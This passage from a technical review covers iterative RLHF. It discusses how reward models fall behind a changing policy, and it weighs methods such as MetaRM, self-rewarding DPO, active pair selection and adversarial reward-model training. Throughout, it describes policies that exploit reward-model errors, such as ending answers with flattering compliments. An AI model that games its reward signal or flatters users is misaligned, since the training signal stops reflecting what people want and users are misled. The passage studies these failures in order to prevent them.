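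The simulation also doesn't show how much the fresh pairs contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with a reward model trained on 4,000 pairs that all came from the starting policy. If that model did as well as the one trained on four rounds of data, the developer could have collected all the pairs at the start.

The policy's starting point mattered a great deal. Restarting each round from the original model, before any reinforcement learning, was the most robust option. Continuing from the latest policy led to overoptimisation again in the second round, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Averaging the parameters of the latest policy with those of its own starting point gave steady improvement but did not recover the worst runs, because a better reward model is of limited use to a policy whose responses barely vary.

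Combining old reward models worked less well than combining the data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the parameters of all four did no better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did almost as well as keeping all the pairs.

The study did not vary the difficulty of the pairs or report accuracy on close ones. The slowdown after three rounds might mean that the pairs had become too close for the reward model to learn much from them, but the same slowdown would appear if a reward model of this size had reached its limits. The gold model appears to label each pair using the exact scores it gives the two responses. If so, even the closest pairs had correct labels, which human annotators could not provide.

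### Measuring a reward model as the policy changes

Wolf and colleagues also wanted to catch errors among the highest rewards, which averages can hide. They rescaled the rewards from the trained model and the gold model to the same mean and variance, then measured the difference between the two distributions. The difference shrank at first as the policy moved towards the kind of responses in the training data, then grew at high KL divergence, fastest in the first round.

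This measure compares the overall distributions of scores without accounting for which response received which score, a limitation that matters for close pairs. If the gold model scores three responses 1, 2 and 3 and the trained model scores them 3, 2 and 1, the distributions are identical even though every pair is in the wrong order.

A more direct method is to compare rewards with the truth on the policy's own answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on questions with known answers, which made it possible to check all 25,600 samples in each run. The predicted chance that an answer was correct differed from the actual rate by an average of 0.074 for the paper's reward and 0.141 for a standard judge built on the same model. The difference between the paper's reward and the policy's true accuracy stayed flat throughout training.

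A fixed reward can therefore remain reliable while the policy changes, at least on questions with an answer key. The result covers a single training run with each reward held fixed, so it provides little evidence about retraining. It also concerns correct and incorrect answers, not pairs of similar quality. But the same method would work over several rounds if developers kept a sample of each policy's responses and obtained reliable labels for them.

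### Habits that both responses share

Old comparisons can be valuable even after the policy stops writing responses like the ones compared. Suppose the first policy cites a source in half its answers, and annotators prefer the answers with citations. The reward model learns this preference, and the policy learns to cite a source every time. In the second round, both responses in every pair have citations, so a reward model retrained from scratch on those pairs alone can't learn from them that annotators prefer citations. If the developer also restarts the policy from the original model, the policy may go back to citing sources half the time.

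If the first reward model overrated praise for the user, the policy may learn to end every answer with a compliment. Annotators might dislike the compliments, but they can't express this by choosing between two responses that both contain one. Adding such pairs to the old data won't correct the reward model's error, however many the developer collects. To correct it, some of the new pairs must include an answer without a compliment.

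Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study a related failure in which a policy exploits an error in the reward model and retraining on the policy's outputs reinforces that error. They point out that ordinary training optimizes the policy as if the reward model were fixed, although the policy's responses help determine the next reward model. Training a foresighted policy would account for that effect.

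In the simplest version of their theory, the reward model learns to match the true utility $U$ of individual responses by minimising squared error. Their formula for the reward that a foresighted policy would maximise then becomes

$$\tilde r(y) = r(y) + c(y)\,\bigl(U(y)-r(y)\bigr),$$

where $r(y)$ is the current reward of a response. The factor $c(y)$ measures how strongly training on that response would change the rewards of the policy's responses in general. Suppose a response has a reward of 5, a true utility of 3 and a factor of 0.5. Its effective reward is 4, because writing it more often would teach the next reward model that such responses are overrated. Ordinary training uses the full 5.

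The factor can be negative for some responses, which makes the correction go the wrong way, but its average over the policy's responses cannot be negative. In practice, Gauthier and colleagues approximate the correction with a penalty. They report that this penalty prevents the collapse in small simulations and when training Llama-3.2-1B. In their small-scale tests, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true utility.

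Wolf and colleagues' reward models were tiny, but they came closer to the gold model with each round, so retraining doesn't inevitably reinforce errors. Those runs restarted the policy every round, which gave PPO varied responses to train on each time. Policies that continued from one round to the next got stuck.

### Keeping the responses different

Developers have several ways to stop the two responses in a pair from becoming too alike. Anthropic worried that reinforcement learning would reduce the variety of its new data, so it collected comparisons from several training snapshots and several rounds at once. Meta sampled responses from both the new and the previous version of Llama 2 and adjusted the temperature, a setting that, when raised, makes unlikely words more likely. After reinforcement learning, the best temperature for picking among 10 to 100 responses was between 1.2 and 1.3.

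The problem is worse when a model learns only from its own judgements. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined a method in which a model writes seven responses to a prompt, scores them itself, and trains with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Over repeated rounds with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold, and the representations of the two responses became more similar.

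The rise in similarity suggests that the model's outputs became more uniform. But part of the ninefold drop may come from the model becoming a worse judge. It picks its own best and worst responses, so if it picks less accurately, GPT-4o-mini will measure a smaller gap between them even if the seven responses are as varied as before.

*AIPO* (2024) found that chosen and rejected responses were much more similar when the policy had written both. According to the paper, this makes it hard for the reward model to rank them accurately, and repeated DPO on such pairs led to ever longer answers.

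Wang and colleagues kept the gap between chosen and rejected responses open by using the original model's worst response as the rejected one whenever it scored below the current model's worst. They also trained a temporary next version of the model and used its best response as the chosen one if it scored higher than the current model's best. With about the same compute, this raised the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval 2 from 19.7% to 29.4%.

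These pairs are easier by design. Training on them can move a policy away from its old behaviour, but a separate reward model trained only on them might learn little more than the original model's style.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) mixes two kinds of comparison. Some pair a response from before a policy update with one from after it, and others come from the reward model's own judgements of the policy's samples. Using either kind alone led to a worse policy than using both. The policy and the reward model were still improving in the second of two rounds, although the researchers measured the reward model on RewardBench, which has few pairs of nearly equal quality. Comparisons across versions are also risky if the newer response is automatically labelled as better, because any bad habit the update introduced would then count as an improvement.

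### Widening the gaps without new labels

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II: Reward Modeling*, which used a vote of ten reward models to assess the labels in HH-RLHF, also proposes a way to update a reward model without new labels. It reports that as PPO changes the policy, the reward model gives the policy's responses increasingly similar scores. The proposed method, MetaRM, uses the original preference pairs together with unlabelled responses from the current policy.

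For $k$ responses to the same prompt, it first computes how far apart the scores are:

$$J = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\bigl(|r_i-r_j|\bigr).$$

It then takes a trial step that changes the reward model's parameters to increase $J$. It computes the ordinary loss on the original pairs at the trial parameters, and uses the gradient of that loss to update the parameters from before the trial step. This favours parameters for which spreading out the new scores would also improve the fit to the old labels. For example, if people preferred clear explanations in the original pairs, the method should favour a reward model that separates the new responses by clarity.

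The team ran several rounds of PPO with a newly adapted reward model each time. Human judges compared the resulting policies with the model before reinforcement learning. These are the shares of comparisons that the trained policy won, with ties counted separately:

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 48% | 63% | 72% | 68% | – |
| Helpfulness | 44% | 65% | 69% | 65% | – |
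| Summarising | 54% | 57% | 63% | 77% | 69% |

Each task improved for three or four rounds and then got worse. The reward kept rising in the last round on HH-RLHF, but the researchers suggest it was no longer fully reliable by then. Old labels can apparently guide the policy for a while, but they can't be used to settle questions the original pairs didn't cover.

The best round also clearly beat ordinary PPO. On helpfulness, human judges preferred the MetaRM policy in 67% of comparisons and the PPO policy in 5%. But the MetaRM policies had been through three or four rounds, and the researchers chose the best round after seeing the results. Comparing against ordinary PPO with the same number of rounds would be fairer, because it would separate the effect of MetaRM from that of longer training.

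The evidence that MetaRM preserves discrimination is also indirect. The adapted reward model spread its scores for the new responses more widely than an ordinary one did, but a wider gap can still favour the worse response. A reward model could increase $J$ by doubling all its rewards, which changes no ranking, or by separating the responses according to length. Pairwise accuracy on labelled pairs from the later policies would show whether the adapted model scores the better response higher.

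### Choosing which new pairs to label

Developers who can afford new labels still have to decide which pairs to send to annotators. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) compared four approaches with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated the annotators. It sampled each label from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so labels for close pairs were unreliable, as they are in practice.

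The offline approach collected every comparison from the initial policy. The periodic approach retrained the reward model and the policy from scratch on all the data so far after every 25,600 labels, then sampled from the new policy. The online approach updated both models after every 64 labels. For each prompt, it sampled 16 responses and requested a label for two of them chosen at random. The fourth approach added a measure of the reward model's uncertainty and used it to guide the choice of responses.

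With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched the offline approach with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to grow, with a million labels achieving as much as a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. Their win rates come from the same simulator that supplied the labels, so the results do not establish how much people would prefer the resulting policy.

Earlier versions of the online approach improved for a while and then deteriorated badly. A correction to the policy updates stopped this without a lower learning rate. The strength of each update depends on the predicted chance that a response wins, minus one half. If the better response has a 64% chance, training pushes its probability up with a strength of 0.14 and pushes the other's down with the same strength. The correction adds a small positive number, such as 0.02, to both values, changing them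 from 0.14 and −0.14 to 0.16 and −0.12. This may have worked because it kept training from making both responses less likely.

This experiment comes closest to comparing informative pairs with ordinary ones over many updates. But a reward model can be uncertain about two responses either because they are nearly equal in quality or because its training data contained nothing like them. Labels are probably more useful in the second case.

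Developers can also search for pairs that the reward model gets wrong. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses an attacking policy to search for responses that one reward model scores highly but on which two reward models disagree. It pairs each one with an above-average response from the original policy and labels the original policy's response as better. It then adds about 1,000 such pairs to the existing data, trains a new reward model from scratch, and attacks it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

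Those pairs are hard because the reward model prefers the wrong response, though the two responses probably differ greatly in quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also targeted the reward model's mistakes in its repeated rounds of curation, but it discarded pairs when annotators couldn't decide which response was better. Neither method shows whether a reward model benefits from more pairs whose responses are nearly equal in quality as the policy improves.

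### An experiment that would separate the effects

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tracks accuracy on close pairs from round to round, or that compares adding close pairs with adding the same number of ordinary ones. Wolf and colleagues' simulation would suit such a study well because its gold model provides the true quality gap for each pair.

After the first round, each run would split into three versions. The current policy would write 16 responses to each prompt, and the versions would differ only in which pair was labelled: a random one, a close one or one with a wide gap. The researchers would have to choose the pairs using the gold model's scores, since the reward model in training might give two responses similar scores only because it can't yet tell them apart. They would also need to match the average quality of the responses across versions. Otherwise, they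 could mistake the benefit of training on better responses for a benefit of training on closer pairs. All versions would keep their earlier pairs and start each policy from the same model.

Every reward model would then be tested on the same close and wide pairs from each round's policies. Accuracy on old pairs would reveal forgetting, and accuracy on new pairs would show whether the reward model had kept up with the policy. If two reward models disagreed on a fifth of the close pairs, about 1,750 close pairs would be enough to detect a difference of 3 percentage points in accuracy 80% of the time. The policies would need a separate comparison at equal KL divergence.

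The researchers should run each version with both exact labels and labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Wolf and colleagues report that each four-round run took about 53 hours on one graphics processor, including the gold model's scoring. Testing three versions with two kinds of label and eight random seeds would require 48 runs, or about 2,500 hours.

Repeating the close-pair test with people would cost more. When the better response has a 64% chance of winning each vote, a majority of 33 votes picks it about 95% of the time, so labeling 1,750 such pairs would take nearly 58,000 votes. The simulation could show whether that expense is justified. If close pairs helped with exact labels but not with noisy ones, developers would do better to pay for more careful labels on their existing close pairs than to collect more pairs.
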